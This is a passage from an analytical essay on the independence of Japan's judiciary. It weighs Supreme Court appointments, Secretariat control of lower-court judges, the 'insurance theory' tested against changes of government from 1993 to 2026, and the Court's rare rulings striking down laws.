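In a more important case, in November 1972, the cabinet of Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka rejected the chief justice's choice for a vacancy on the Supreme Court. Chief Justice Ishida, who had led the campaign against the Young Jurists League, wanted Yorihiro Naito, the president of the Nagoya High Court. The cabinet instead appointed Yasuo Kishigami, the president of the Tokyo High Court. The explanation in the press was that justices came from the presidencies of the Tokyo and Osaka high courts. But by Shunsuke Sato's count, 11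 presidents of other high courts have reached the Supreme Court, some of them from Nagoya. Some judges said that the LDP considered Naito too progressive and disliked his tolerance of the League, whose members he had not ordered to resign.

If those judges were right, this is the kind of case Haley asked for, in which the Chief Justice and the party wanted different people and the party prevailed. A political motive is the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain, because it is inferred from colleagues' accounts and the weakness of the official reason.

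No cabinet has refused the Court's own candidate since then. Cabinets may have lost interest, or the Court may have learned to propose candidates they would accept. A 1997 appointment suggests the second explanation. The bar federation recommended Akira Arai, who had represented Saburo Ienaga, a professor who accused the government of censoring his school history textbook. The Court's leaders expected the LDP-led cabinet to reject Arai, so Chief Justice Toru Miyoshi recommended Toshifumi Motohara, who was lower on the bar's list, and the cabinet appointed him.

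In Arai's case, senior judges appear to have done what the butler argument predicts, according to a book by Yomiuri journalists. But the case concerns a lawyer's seat, and Haley had already accepted that politics might matter there. The Court's leaders may also have disliked Arai themselves.

Eisaku Sato, who was prime minister from 1964 to 1972, promised Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador to Washington, a seat on the Court before Shimoda left the foreign service. The cabinet appointed Shimoda in January 1971 without asking the Court's opinion, and the Court complained. Shimoda was one of the eight justices behind the 1973 strike ruling. But Sato's cabinet had also appointed Kotaro Irokawa, the only justice who voted to acquit in that case, even though prosecutors objected that he had represented workers in many labor disputes. A prime minister intent on controlling the Court would probably not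 have appointed him.

Shimoda held one of the three seats for officials and professors. Haley's argument fits these seats least well, because the cabinet finds candidates for them itself, while nominations for the other twelve now pass through the Court.

### A candidate whom the judges refused

Prosecutors recommended Minoru Tsuda, the senior civil servant at the Justice Ministry, for a seat on the Court three times between 1971 and 1973. In April 1971 the Court opposed him, and the cabinet gave in, partly because it had just ignored the Court over Shimoda. A month later the cabinet tried to appoint him to another vacancy. Ishida objected when he met the prime minister and asked for a different prosecutor, whom the cabinet appointed.

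In 1973 a new prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, planned to appoint Tsuda when Ishida retired. Ishida opposed Tsuda again. Tomokazu Murakami, whom Tanaka had asked to become Chief Justice, also objected and delayed accepting the post. The cabinet dropped Tsuda, and Murakami accepted.

The Court gave respectable reasons, such as the need for a former career judge on the five-member bench with the vacancy. Shunsuke Sato thinks an old quarrel mattered more. In 1959 Tsuda had promoted a plan to make prosecutors' pay equal to judges', and Ishida had led the judges who defeated it.

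Tsuda's failure is better evidence for Haley's view than Yaguchi's visit to Kaifu, because this time the two sides plainly disagreed. Two LDP prime ministers gave up a candidate they were ready to appoint, which would not normally happen if senior judges simply served the party. The most likely reason for the opposition was a dispute over status between judges and prosecutors.

After these fights, the justice minister no longer collected recommendations or advised the prime minister on appointments. The bar and the prosecutors began sending their candidates through the Court, whose Secretariat passes the names to the prime minister's office with its own views. For the lawyers' seats, the Court can reorder or shorten the bar's list.

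Shunsuke Sato concludes that Ishida kept politicians out of the courts by making the courts more conservative himself, and that LDP cabinets and the Court then learned to coordinate. He draws here on *Stifling Judicial Independence from Within*, a study of the Japanese judiciary by the political scientists David O'Brien and Yasuo Ohkoshi. The legal scholar David Law similarly argues that cabinets defer to the professions' recommendations because the professions usually recommend people the cabinet will accept.

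This account fits the refusals of Naito, Arai and Tsuda better than Haley's account or Ramseyer and Rasmusen's. Senior judges gained control of personnel, and the LDP gained courts that seldom caused it trouble. Neither side had to propose this bargain openly. The account also explains why senior judges could defeat a prime minister over Tsuda, who was no threat to the LDP's policies, while Ishida could not get Naito appointed. But the evidence is only three cases, two of them from the same few years.

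### The Abe appointments

Shinzo Abe, who returned as LDP prime minister in December 2012, revived the argument. In early 2017 a lawyer's seat on the Court fell vacant, and the bar federation recommended seven people. Shunsuke Sato, citing the Asahi newspaper, writes that Abe's government wanted a wider choice and that the Court responded by adding several names. The cabinet then appointed Atsushi Yamaguchi, a criminal-law scholar from the University of Tokyo who was not on the bar's list and had registered as a lawyer only six months earlier. The federation's president told its board that the cabinet had broken a long-standing practice.

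Asking for more than one candidate was not new. A government note from the early 2000s, *On the Appointment of Supreme Court Justices*, explains that the Chief Justice normally presented several candidates for a judge's, lawyer's or prosecutor's seat and indicated the most suitable. The bar had offered seven in 2017. The unusual step was going outside the bar's list, which LDP cabinets had often done in the 1960s and 1970s but no cabinet had done for decades. The appointment shows that the cabinet kept the power to choose, but it is weak evidence of party control. As the law professor Colin Jones wrote in The Japan Times (2017), Yamaguchi had worked closely with the Justice Ministry, which would have reassured any government.

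Jones also discussed Katsuyuki Kizawa, a lawyer appointed in 2016. Kizawa had been a classmate of Kotaro Kake, an old friend of Abe's, and had sat since 2013 on the board of the educational foundation that Kake chaired. In 2017 Abe faced accusations of favoring the foundation in licensing a new school. Haley had complained that Ramseyer and Rasmusen never looked for appointments of friends and cronies, and Kizawa's appointment might be one. But he was among the bar's nominees, and Shunsuke Sato does not list his appointment as a departure from the bar's recommendations.

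In a third appointment, in 2013, Abe chose Tsuneyuki Yamamoto, who had been head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the office that advises the government on what the constitution allows. This hardly looks like an attempt to fill the Court with allies, since the bureau had long read Article 9 more strictly than Abe wished. The Japan Times' *For no war Article 9 any reinterpretation will do* (2013) said that the Supreme Court was apparently a good place to send lawyers with inconvenient opinions. Heads of the bureau had often become justices, so the appointment was not unusual. Abe seems to have cared more about who ran the bureau than about one of the Court's fifteen votes.

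### Judges under senior judges

A judge in a branch office depends on the Secretariat for the next posting, whoever chooses the justices. Scholars disagree far less about this. Haley readily accepts it, and Ramseyer and Rasmusen write that under this system the judiciary is independent even if the judges are not. Haley reports that O'Brien and Ohkoshi, and the law professor Setsuo Miyazawa, whose 1991 paper is titled *Administrative Control of Japanese Judges*, see the failure to reappoint Yasuaki Miyamoto in 1971 as evidence of how firmly conservative senior judges controlled their juniors.

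Haley estimates that over a third of judges openly protested that decision in some way, and newspapers across the country covered the affair. Writing around 2003, he knew of no judge whom the Secretariat had refused to reappoint since then. In his account, the Secretariat kept control through postings and promotions instead, which attracted no public outcry. Haley also argues that most League members did at least as well as the average judge, and that the minority who did worse, no more than 50 of about 140, had defied Supreme Court precedent. This supports his case that the LDP was not behind their treatment, but the judges concerned still had reason to expect that a ruling could lose them a good post.

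A former judge's testimony is consistent with this. Hiroshi Segi left the bench in 2012 after more than thirty years and became a law professor. In his 2014 bestseller *Zetsubo no saibansho* ("Courts of Despair"), he described judges who watched the Secretariat for signs of what it wanted and conformed because it decided where they would work next. This is one man's account, and he is a strong critic of the system. But he had worked in the Secretariat, and his description resembles Haley's picture of a closely monitored bureaucracy, except that Segi disliked it.

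In July 2024 Hiroshi Takeuchi, a judge then serving at the Tsu District Court in central Japan, sued the state because a transfer had reduced his regional allowance, a salary supplement that is highest in Tokyo. He argued that Article 80 of the constitution forbids such a pay cut. The allowance depends on where a judge works, and other civil servants receive it too, so a lower one is not in itself a sign of punishment. But the Secretariat can reduce a judge's take-home pay through a transfer without changing the judge's step on the pay scale.

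Senior judges also supervise other judges' conduct outside the courtroom. Jones describes how Saburo Tokura, as president of the Tokyo High Court, formally warned Judge Kiichi Okaguchi over undignified pictures that Okaguchi had posted on Twitter. Okaguchi also used his account for witty comments on the legal system and the government. Many court systems would object to the pictures, so the warning is poor evidence of political control, but it came from a senior judge who would soon join the Supreme Court.

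Judges may also come to share the government's outlook without anyone rewarding them for it. Some spend years on loan to the Justice Ministry and then return to the bench. Itsuro Terada, who became Chief Justice in 2014, spent almost 25 years as a prosecutor on loan to the ministry and other government agencies. Law (2011), who did fieldwork in Japan in 2008, counts these exchanges among the influences on the courts. The lawyer Hiroshi Saito, a critic of the Supreme Court, says exchanges in administrative law began to increase rapidly in 1971, when the Court was also moving against the League.

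*Japanese Justice Revisited*, an article on the website Nippon.com, goes further than Haley would, arguing that cabinets can use their appointment power to reward career judges who defer to government policy and punish those who do not. Naito's rejection supports this claim for Supreme Court seats. Nobody has produced a comparable case for ordinary postings, where the Secretariat's own preferences would explain the same rewards and punishments.

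### The case for managing judges

In their 2005 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen defend this management of judges, mainly because predictable rulings let people settle disputes without a trial.

Suppose a lender claims 10 million yen from a borrower, and a trial would cost each side 1 million. If the lender thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, it will not settle for less than 6 million, its expected winnings of 7 million minus the cost of the trial. If the borrower thinks the lender has only a 40 percent chance, it will not pay more than 5 million, so they go to court. If judges decide such cases so uniformly that the two estimates move to 60 and 55 percent, the lender will accept 5 million and the borrower will pay up to 6.5 million. They can then settle anywhere in between and save the 2 million yen that a trial would cost them.

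As evidence that the system works, Ramseyer and Rasmusen cite the number of judges and the speed of the courts. The United States has about twice Japan's population but 27,000 judges and magistrates to Japan's 3,000. Even so, Japanese courts finish 55 percent of their cases within a year and 78 percent within two, compared with 65 and 85 percent in American federal district courts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen say this part of their argument is more speculative than the rest.

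These figures don't show that management is the cause. Japan kept lawyers scarce for decades by failing nearly everyone who took the training institute's entrance examination, and fewer lawyers probably meant fewer lawsuits. Haley calculates that district court judges each decide over 1,100 cases a year, and he thinks this load makes them put quick disposal ahead of treating similar cases alike across the country. A comparison with Germany would be more informative, since its courts, which Haley calls Japan's closest model, have neither a central personnel office nor nationwide rotation.

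Frank Upham, a law professor who had earlier reviewed the dispute between Haley and his opponents, argues in *In Search of a Rule of Law Model* (2023) that Japan is a better example of the rule of law than the United States, where judges' politics are so visible. He does not conclude that Japan's courts are better, or that either country should copy the other. He also warns that a "nameless, faceless judiciary" can have strong political preferences of its own.

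Ramseyer and Rasmusen call the political harm from managed judges "trivial". They argue that most lawsuits have no political content, and that in the few that do, judges who helped the LDP usually gave voters what they wanted because the LDP was the majority party.

The share of cases that are political is a poor measure of the harm, because one ruling on Article 9 or on strikes by public employees affects far more people than thousands of debt claims. The appeal to majority rule is weaker still, because some of the disputed cases were about elections. From 1967 until its defeat in 1993, the LDP won less than half the vote in every general election for the lower house. It stayed in power partly because districts gave rural voters extra weight, and it benefited from the canvassing ban. Judges who upheld those rules helped decide who would count as the majority, so its approval cannot show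 that their rulings did no harm.

Most of the benefits Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe do not depend on political punishment. A personnel office could reward speed and accuracy, as the Secretariat seems to have done in tax cases, without harming the careers of judges who rule against the government on constitutional questions. This would be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell why the Secretariat sent a particular judge to a branch office.

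## Changes of government as a test: 1993, 2009 and the years since 2024

If the LDP kept judges dependent because it expected to stay in office, the treatment of judges should have changed once the party could no longer expect that. The LDP lost power in 1993 and 2009, and in 2024 and 2025 the coalition it led lost its majorities in both houses of parliament.

In *The Case for Managed Judges*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen set out the changes to look for in the courts after 1993. A party unsure of winning the next election should appoint younger Supreme Court justices, who would still be on the bench after it left office. Prime ministers from other parties should choose more justices from the bar and the universities, where left-leaning lawyers had mostly made their careers under the LDP. In the lower courts, a new government that wanted to use the Secretariat for its own purposes would have it promote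 different judges, while one that wanted insurance against losing power would weaken the Secretariat's hold over all judges.

These predictions allow for politicians trying either to capture the courts or to protect them, so almost any large change would have fit the theory. A lack of change would have been hard for the theory to explain.

### The LDP loses office and returns

The faction that left the LDP in 1993 belonged to Ichiro Ozawa, once a candidate for prime minister. In the election that followed, the LDP won 223 of 511 seats, far more than any other party. Morihiro Hosokawa, another former LDP politician, formed a coalition without it and governed for eight months. His successor, Tsutomu Hata, governed for about two months.

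The Socialists, who had 70 seats, then formed a coalition with the LDP, which they had opposed for four decades, and their leader, Tomiichi Murayama, became prime minister in 1994. He promptly gave up his party's opposition to the Self-Defense Forces and to the security treaty with the United States. An LDP prime minister took over in January 1996. After that, the LDP usually governed with smaller partners, and it did not win another lower-house election majority until 2005.

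Hosokawa's government also replaced the old election districts, which had helped keep the opposition divided, with a system based mainly on single-seat districts. This gave small parties a reason to merge. Many observers expected two large parties to alternate in power. According to the insurance theory, politicians leave judges alone under those conditions.

### Nine new justices

Hosokawa appointed four Supreme Court justices and Murayama five. By September 1995 the two of them had named a majority of the Court.

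Hosokawa and Murayama did not choose young justices. Justices appointed between 1983 and 1992 were 64.3 years old on average, and those appointed between 1993 and 1997 were 64.0. Ramseyer and Rasmusen put the average at 64.8 for Hosokawa's justices and 62.6 for Murayama's. *Predicting Court Outcomes through Political Preferences*, by Ramseyer, gives 63.0 and 62.2, mostly because it lists one prosecutor as five years younger. In both sets of figures, all nine justices were at least 60 when appointed, and all had retired by 2005. Tetsu Katayama, the Socialist who chose the first fifteen justices in 1947, fit the theory better. His appointees averaged 59, and some were as young as 53.

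Hosokawa and Murayama also kept the reserved seats, and each of their nine appointees replaced someone from the same profession. Hosokawa chose a judge, a lawyer, a prosecutor and a labor ministry official, Hisako Takahashi, who became the first woman on the Court. Murayama chose two lawyers, a judge, a prosecutor and a diplomat. Neither picked a law professor, and the bar's share of appointments fell slightly.

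Murayama's appointee, Masao Fujii, had belonged to the Young Jurists League in the 1960s but resigned as soon as the controversy began. He went on to an excellent career and was already running the Osaka High Court when Murayama took office, so his appointment does not look like a Socialist reward for an old sympathizer. When the post of Chief Justice fell vacant in November 1995, Murayama gave it to Toru Miyoshi, a career judge whom an LDP prime minister had put on the Court three years earlier.

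Ramseyer also asked whether the nine voted differently from other justices. He counted the opinions that 37 justices appointed between 1983 and 1995 published in their first three years. LDP appointees wrote an average of 1.43 dissents each, Hosokawa's appointees 1.25 and Murayama's 1.60. The justices' earlier careers made more difference than the party in power, with former lawyers averaging 2.38 dissents and former career judges 0.75.

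He then examined the twelve full-Court decisions between 1993 and 2002 in which at least one justice wrote separately. If Hosokawa and Murayama had picked reformers, their appointees should have tended to vote together, but they sided with LDP appointees about as often as with one another.

Only a large difference would show up in a sample of nine justices and twelve cases, especially on a court where open disagreement is so rare. In 1995, only three of its 168 published decisions contained a dissent. Still, neither the votes nor the appointments suggest an attempt to change the Court. This is what one would expect from Haley's account, in which the cabinet has little real choice.

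### The Secretariat after 1993

Ramseyer and Rasmusen looked for changes in the lower courts by comparing judges who had joined at ten-year intervals. They estimated how each trait, such as a University of Tokyo degree, affected postings before 1993 and how much that effect changed afterward.

Most of the old pattern continued. The Secretariat still favored University of Tokyo graduates for first postings. It sent 63 percent of those who joined in 1998 to the Tokyo District Court, compared with 23 percent of other recruits. Judges who had begun there still tended to get better posts later.

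The political part of the comparison concerns former members of the League. The last of them to become judges joined the courts in 1968, so their late careers, from the 25th to the 35th year, ran from 1993 to 2003. Ramseyer and Rasmusen compared them with judges who had joined in 1958 and reached the same stage ten years earlier. They added a few judges from neighboring years to each group to include more League members.

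| Average share of late career in administrative posts | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Former League members | 50% | 48% |
| Other judges | 69% | 60% |

Membership was associated with about 1.75 fewer years in administrative posts over the decade, after controlling for education, examination record, sex and first posting. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found no significant change in this penalty after 1993. They conclude that neither a Socialist prime minister nor the LDP's loss of its secure position helped judges who had shown left-wing sympathies 25 years earlier.

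The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The sample contained only 134 judges, and the penalty was significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated change after 1993 was close to zero, but its margin of error, judging from the published test statistic, was about two and a half years in either direction. The study would probably not have detected a change even if the penalty had disappeared or doubled.

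A continuing gap would not prove continuing discrimination either. By 1993, a judge whom the Secretariat had passed over for administrative work since the 1970s had less experience of it than colleagues of the same age, so even a politically neutral personnel office might have preferred those colleagues. The equation controls for a judge's first posting but not for the twenty or so years that followed.

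### Recruits and resignations

Lawyers and judges might have reacted to the LDP's defeat even if the Secretariat did not. In *Managed Courts under Unstable Political Environments*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen reasoned that conservative graduates would find the courts less attractive if another party might soon run the country. Left-wing graduates would not necessarily replace them, because the LDP might return and the Secretariat's staff, hired during the LDP years, might reject left-wing applicants. The courts would then have fewer good applicants and more resignations.

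They tested this on all 2,502 judges hired directly into the courts between 1971 and 2001 and a random one-in-eight sample of 1,605 lawyers from the bar's directory. Before 1993, a University of Tokyo graduate was 3.3 percentage points more likely than a comparable graduate of most other universities to become a judge rather than a lawyer, but after 1993 a Tokyo graduate was 3.7 points less likely to do so.

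This was partly because the courts were hiring more people. A larger class includes lower-ranked applicants, whatever their views of the government. When Ramseyer and Rasmusen looked at only the 50 judges in each year who had failed the entrance examination least often, the drop among University of Tokyo graduates shrank by more than half.

The decline among Kyoto graduates was steeper, but it began too early to be explained by the LDP's defeat in 1993. They made up 11 percent of new judges in the early 1970s, 5 percent in the late 1980s and under 1 percent in 1991 and 1992, when the LDP was still in office and few people expected it to lose power.

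The results on resignations depend heavily on which other factors the equation includes. In a simple comparison, judges appear less likely to leave early after 1993. When Ramseyer and Rasmusen controlled for the growing number of judgeships, which improved the prospects of those who stayed, the result reversed. In their fullest version, which also controls for the demand for private lawyers, judges were clearly more likely to resign after 1993. But early resignations began to increase in the late 1980s, when a booming economy made private practice unusually profitable.

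Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe all this as "mildly supporting" their hypothesis, which seems right. A few people may have come to see a judicial career as riskier after 1993, but if so, they expected a change in the courts that didn't happen.

### Why so little changed

The simplest explanation is that the governments without an LDP prime minister were too short-lived and too weak. Hosokawa's coalition had more urgent business. Murayama depended on the LDP for his majority, and all his justice ministers came from that party. The two prime ministers' appointees became a majority of the Court only four months before the LDP took back the premiership.

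Judges also had good reason to expect the LDP to return. A judge who was 40 in 1994 had another 25 years to serve, and would have been foolish to risk that career to please a cabinet that might not last until the summer. The people who ran the Secretariat had done well under the old system and had chosen their own likely successors. Even a determined reformer would have needed years to replace them.

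These points account well for the period from 1993 to 1996, but they do not explain what the LDP did next. It returned to power knowing that it could lose, and it had the time and the votes to protect itself. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that parliament could have ended the regular transfers by passing a statute under which judges were appointed to particular courts. The constitution would have allowed this. But the LDP kept the transfers and kept appointing justices in their sixties.

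Ramseyer and Rasmusen offer several possible reasons. One is that mutual restraint is worthwhile only if each party expects the other to keep to it, and the LDP may have believed that its opponents would use the courts against it whatever it did.

Or the party may have liked the judiciary it had. The courts were conservative and chose their own leaders, so they would probably stay conservative under another government. If the LDP had started appointing justices at 50, it would have encouraged its successors to do the same. LDP leaders may also have felt safer than outsiders thought they should. Ramseyer and Rasmusen seem to favor this last guess, and they asked readers to look back in ten years and tell them if they were right.

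Ramseyer later added the possibility that Hosokawa and Murayama left the courts alone on purpose. If they expected the parties to alternate in power from then on, they might have hoped to start a habit of mutual restraint. On this reading, appointing ordinary justices was itself the change the theory predicts.

Any of these explanations could be true, but a theory that can accommodate this result is harder to refute. The theory attributed the tight management of judges before 1993 to the LDP's confidence that it would stay in power. When the management continued after that confidence was gone, the theory needed an extra assumption about what politicians believed, for which nobody has direct evidence. Ramseyer and Rasmusen concede that their theory may not describe Japan. Haley's account needs no such assumption, since senior judges who run the courts for their own reasons would have no cause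 to stop when a cabinet fell.

### The court reforms of 2001 to 2004

A few years later an LDP-led government did carry out the largest reform of the courts since the occupation. In 1999 the cabinet set up the Justice System Reform Council, with thirteen members, most of them from outside the courts. The council reported in June 2001, and over the next three years parliament and the Supreme Court put most of its proposals into effect. The best-known reform created mixed panels of professional judges and ordinary citizens to try serious criminal cases, and these panels began work in 2009. Other reforms opened new law schools and raised the number of lawyers.

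An advisory commission on lower-court appointments, which began work in 2003, was the change most relevant to judges' independence. The Supreme Court must ask the commission whether each applicant, and each judge at the end of a ten-year term, is suitable before it draws up its list for the cabinet. Six of the eleven members are academics and others from outside the legal professions, and the rest are judges, lawyers and a prosecutor. The Court chooses the members and is not bound by their advice.

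The commission would make it harder for the Secretariat to repeat what it did to Yasuaki Miyamoto in 1971. Leaving a judge off the list now requires presenting the case to people who do not work for the courts. A second reform, in 2004, formalized the evaluation of judges, who can ask to see their written evaluations and object to them.

Neither reform would have helped Shigeo Fukushima much. He complained about his postings, which the Secretariat still decides, along with raises. The reforms opened up reappointment, the part of the system that the Secretariat had used least, since refusals had always been rare.

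The insurance theory can explain the timing. The LDP was governing in coalition, and the Democratic Party, a new rival formed partly by former LDP politicians, was growing at each election. In 2004 parliament amended the law on suits against the government so that more people could sue and courts could suspend an official decision somewhat more easily while a case was pending. Both changes would have been useful to a party that expected to be in opposition soon.

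But the pressure for reform came largely from elsewhere. Business federations wanted faster courts and more lawyers because they expected deregulation to move disputes from the ministries into litigation. The bar had campaigned for decades against recruiting judges straight from training and wanted them drawn from experienced lawyers, but the council did not go that far. A party preparing for a loss of power would have started with transfers and pay steps, since a hostile successor could use those to pressure judges. The reforms look more like a response to complaints that the courts were slow and closed than an attempt to protect judges from the next cabinet.

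### The Democratic Party in government

The LDP's defeat in 2009 is a better test than its defeat in 1993, because this time the party expected to lose. It had lost control of the upper house in July 2007, and its popularity collapsed in the following year. If the LDP was ever going to give judges more protection out of self-interest, it would have done so in these two years.

It passed no law to that effect. In November 2008 the cabinet of Taro Aso appointed a new Chief Justice, Hironobu Takesaki, who came directly from the presidency of the Tokyo High Court without having sat on the Supreme Court. At 64 he had more than five years left to serve. A cabinet that expected to lose might well want a Chief Justice who would outlast its successor, and Takesaki did. But the more usual explanation is that he had worked on introducing the new criminal panels, which were due to start six months later.

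In August 2009 the Democratic Party won 308 seats in the lower house, then the most any party had won since the war, according to *A Landslide for Takaichi's LDP* (2026). It governed until December 2012. Hosokawa's and Murayama's excuses apply less strongly to the Democratic Party, because it had a large majority of its own in the lower house and its cabinets filled ten of the Court's fifteen seats in just over three years.

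The ten were four career judges, three practicing lawyers, two prosecutors and a law professor who had once been a judge. All were in their sixties. By Shunsuke Sato's count, cabinets had hardly ever departed from the recommendations since 1980, so the Democratic Party evidently did not usually choose its own people. It also left the Secretariat as it was. Takesaki remained Chief Justice throughout, so the party never had the chance to fill the post that matters most to lower-court judges.

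When the LDP returned to power, it treated these justices like its own appointees. In 2014 Shinzo Abe's cabinet made Itsuro Terada Chief Justice, although he had joined the Court under the Democratic Party. The cabinet would hardly have promoted him if it had regarded its rival's appointees as political opponents.

This is limited evidence. The Democratic Party lost control of the upper house in 2010, changed prime ministers twice and had to deal with the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Many of its leaders had come from the LDP and largely agreed with it on the questions that had once divided the courts. Nobody can repeat the comparison of League members for these years, because the last of them had reached retirement age.

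Even so, two large parties had now each spent time in office and in opposition, and neither had attacked the courts or protected them. This could be the mutual restraint that the insurance theory describes, but it could equally be indifference to a judiciary that chose its own leaders and seldom caused trouble. To tell the two apart, one would need a case in which a government had something to gain by interfering and held back.

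### The LDP since 2024

After 2012 the LDP again seemed secure for more than a decade. In October 2024, voters angry about its fundraising scandals took away its coalition's lower-house majority, and in July 2025 the coalition lost its upper-house majority too. Komeito, the LDP's partner for 26 years, left the coalition in October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi became LDP leader. Takaichi replaced it with the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin), but the two parties were short of a majority in the lower house.

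Takaichi called an election for February 8, 2026. The LDP won 315 of 465 seats, up from 198, according to the official count reported in The Star's *Japan election results confirm super-majority for Takaichi's party* (2026). It became the first party in the postwar period to hold two-thirds of the lower house. The main opposition group, an alliance formed weeks earlier by Komeito and the Constitutional Democratic Party, fell from 172 seats to 49.

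The ruling parties remain a minority in the upper house. PISM (2026), a Polish institute of international affairs, counts 101 LDP members and 19 from Ishin out of 248. But a two-thirds vote of the lower house can pass a bill that the upper house has rejected, so the LDP can now legislate without any other party's consent. It could reverse almost any ruling that rests on a statute. Its leaders need not face another lower-house election until 2030, although *Takaichi's Big Win* (2026) points to an LDP leadership contest in September 2027 and an upper-house election in the summer of 2028.

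The opposition has not recovered. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Opposition ist so tief gespalten wie noch nie*, described it in November as more divided than ever. This resembles the earlier situation, when one large party faced several weak ones.

The LDP's popularity is less certain. A Mainichi newspaper poll at the end of November 2026 found 41 percent approving of the cabinet and 45 percent disapproving, the highest disapproval since Takaichi took office, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi Cabinet's disapproval rating hits record high* (2026). Polls differ a good deal, and in October News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Marks One Year With Approval Ratings Above 60%* reported much higher approval. The speed of the LDP's recovery matters more for the theory. The party went from losing its majority to winning two-thirds of the seats in 16 months, and a party that can gain over a hundred seats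 in one election can lose them in the next. Takaichi has a bigger majority than any LDP leader had in the 1970s, when the party's leaders could plan for decades in office, but she probably has less reason to count on keeping it.

During those 16 months the LDP had its best reason since 2009 to want courts that no government could control, but it needed opposition votes to pass any law, which made such courts hard to create. It now has the votes but is in less immediate danger of losing power.

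The constitutional changes under discussion in 2026 mostly concern matters other than the courts. In April the ruling parties proposed a committee to draft amendments, naming national emergencies and an explicit mention of the Self-Defense Forces in Article 9 as its themes, according to ConstitutionNet's *In Japan, ruling parties propose forming constitutional amendment drafting committee* (2026). Jiji Press's *LDP, JIP, DPFP Seek Emergency Clause in Constitution* (2026) reported in May that the LDP, Ishin and one opposition party wanted to let lawmakers stay in office past the end of their terms after a massive disaster. Any amendment would also need two-thirds of the upper house and a majority in a referendum.

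Neither proposal would change how judges are chosen or posted. But the change to Article 9 would settle the question on which judges like Fukushima most directly threatened LDP policy, so the government would have less need to worry about who interprets the constitution.

Two other parties have proposed new courts. Sanseito, a right-wing populist party that won 15 seats in February, has a draft constitution that would create a military court, according to Unseen Japan's *Sanseito Constitution*. Ishin's plan is closer to the concerns of the insurance theory, because it would give a defeated party a way to challenge its successor's laws as soon as they passed. In 2016, while in opposition, Ishin published a draft amendment that included a constitutional court, according to a profile of the party, *Japan Innovation Party*. The prime minister or a quarter of the members of either house could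 ask this court to rule on a law without waiting for someone to sue. Ishin is now in government with the LDP, and the two parties did not include a constitutional court among the themes they named in April.

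## Rulings: how often Japan's Supreme Court has stopped the government

Japan's Supreme Court has the last word on whether a law is constitutional, but it has seldom used that power against parliament. On February 18, 2026, it struck down a rule that barred people under adult guardianship from working as security guards. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Rules Work-Bar Provision Unconstitutional*, this was the fourteenth time since World War II that the Court had held a law or ordinance unconstitutional.

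| Ruling | What the Court held unconstitutional |
|---|---|
| April 1973 | Harsher penalties for killing a parent than for other murders |
| April 1975 | A ban on opening a pharmacy too close to another one |
| April 1976 | The distribution of lower-house seats in the 1972 election |
| July 1985 | The distribution of lower-house seats in the 1983 election |
| April 1987 | Limits on dividing jointly owned forests |
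| September 2002 | Limits on the post office's liability for registered mail |
| September 2005 | Limits on voting by citizens living abroad |
| June 2008 | Denial of nationality to some children of unmarried Japanese fathers |
| September 2013 | Smaller inheritances for children born outside marriage |
| December 2015 | A ban on women remarrying within six months, beyond the first 100 days |
| May 2022 | The exclusion of citizens abroad from the vote on Supreme Court justices |
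| October 2023 | Sterilization as a condition for changing legal gender |
| July 2024 | Forced sterilization under the former eugenics law |
| February 2026 | The ban on security guards under guardianship |

The Court made five of these rulings in its first 55 years and nine in the 24 years since. The LDP's hold on office does not explain the timing well. The Court struck down no law while the Democratic Party governed, from 2009 to 2012, but five in the next twelve years, when the LDP again looked secure.

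Other high courts strike down far more laws than Japan's. Law (2011), in *Why Has Judicial Review Failed in Japan?*, counted eight laws struck down in Japan in over six decades, while Germany's Constitutional Court had struck down 611 since 1951. Between 1953 and 2009, the US Supreme Court struck down 262 acts of Congress and 634 state and local laws. The acts of Congress are the fairer comparison because Japan has no states, and they alone number more than thirty times Japan's total.

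### What the count leaves out

A court might strike down few laws because parliament passes few unconstitutional ones. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on the constitution, reviews the cabinet's bills before they reach parliament. Law writes that the Bureau has about 80 officials on loan from other agencies, roughly a tenth of them judges and lawyers. Some scholars and judges say it catches the flaws that a court would otherwise find.

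The list of fourteen gives this some support. The rule on killing a parent dated from 1907, long before the present constitution. The Bureau mainly reviews cabinet bills, but individual members of parliament introduced both the eugenics law and the law on changing legal gender.

But France has a similar reviewing body, and its Constitutional Council still found fault with 124 of the 317 laws and treaties it examined between 1959 and 2006. That share is high partly because, for most of those years, only certain politicians could refer a law to the Council, and they chose laws they thought were vulnerable. Even so, careful drafting evidently does not remove every constitutional problem. The Bureau also belongs to the cabinet, so a prime minister can change its advice by replacing its head, but cannot do the same with the Supreme Court.

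The count also depends on who sues. People who expect to lose usually save their money, so a very deferential court may receive few strong cases. Matsui's *Why Is the Japanese Supreme Court So Conservative?* describes legal rules that prevent other challenges from being decided. In 1952 the Socialist politician Mosaburo Suzuki asked the Court to declare the National Police Reserve, the forerunner of the Self-Defense Forces, unconstitutional. The justices refused because they could judge a law only while deciding an actual dispute. Someone who challenges an official decision must also show a personal legal interest, and the Naganuma residents ultimately lost because they no longer had one. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can take a law directly to the Constitutional Court, which accounts for some of the gap between the two countries.

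The count also excludes rulings against official acts. In 1997 the Court held that Ehime prefecture had violated the separation of religion and state by paying for offerings at Yasukuni Shrine. The shrine honors Japan's war dead, and many LDP conservatives are devoted to it. That ruling probably bothered the party more than the registered mail ruling, which is one of the fourteen.

### Unequal election districts

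The election districts mattered more to the LDP than any other law on the list, because they gave extra weight to the rural voters the party depended on. Law cites research suggesting that this extra weight probably gave the LDP a majority in some years when fair districts would not have. One justice told Law that the LDP was "permitted by the people" to benefit for the sake of stability.

The Court worked out its approach in 1976, in a case about the 1972 election. It first asks whether the gap between districts in voters per seat is too large. If it is, the districts are in a "state of unconstitutionality", and the Court asks whether parliament has had a reasonable time to correct them. The law itself is unconstitutional only if parliament has let that time pass. If so, the Court must then decide whether to void the election.

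In 1976 the Court ruled that parliament had waited too long to redraw the districts, but it let the election result stand. Voiding the result would have removed the members for the challenged districts without making those districts fair, and the remaining members would have had to draw the new map. The Court borrowed this solution from administrative law, which lets judges leave an unlawful decision in force if canceling it would badly harm the public. The election law expressly excluded elections from this rule, so the Court relied on what it called the general principle behind it.

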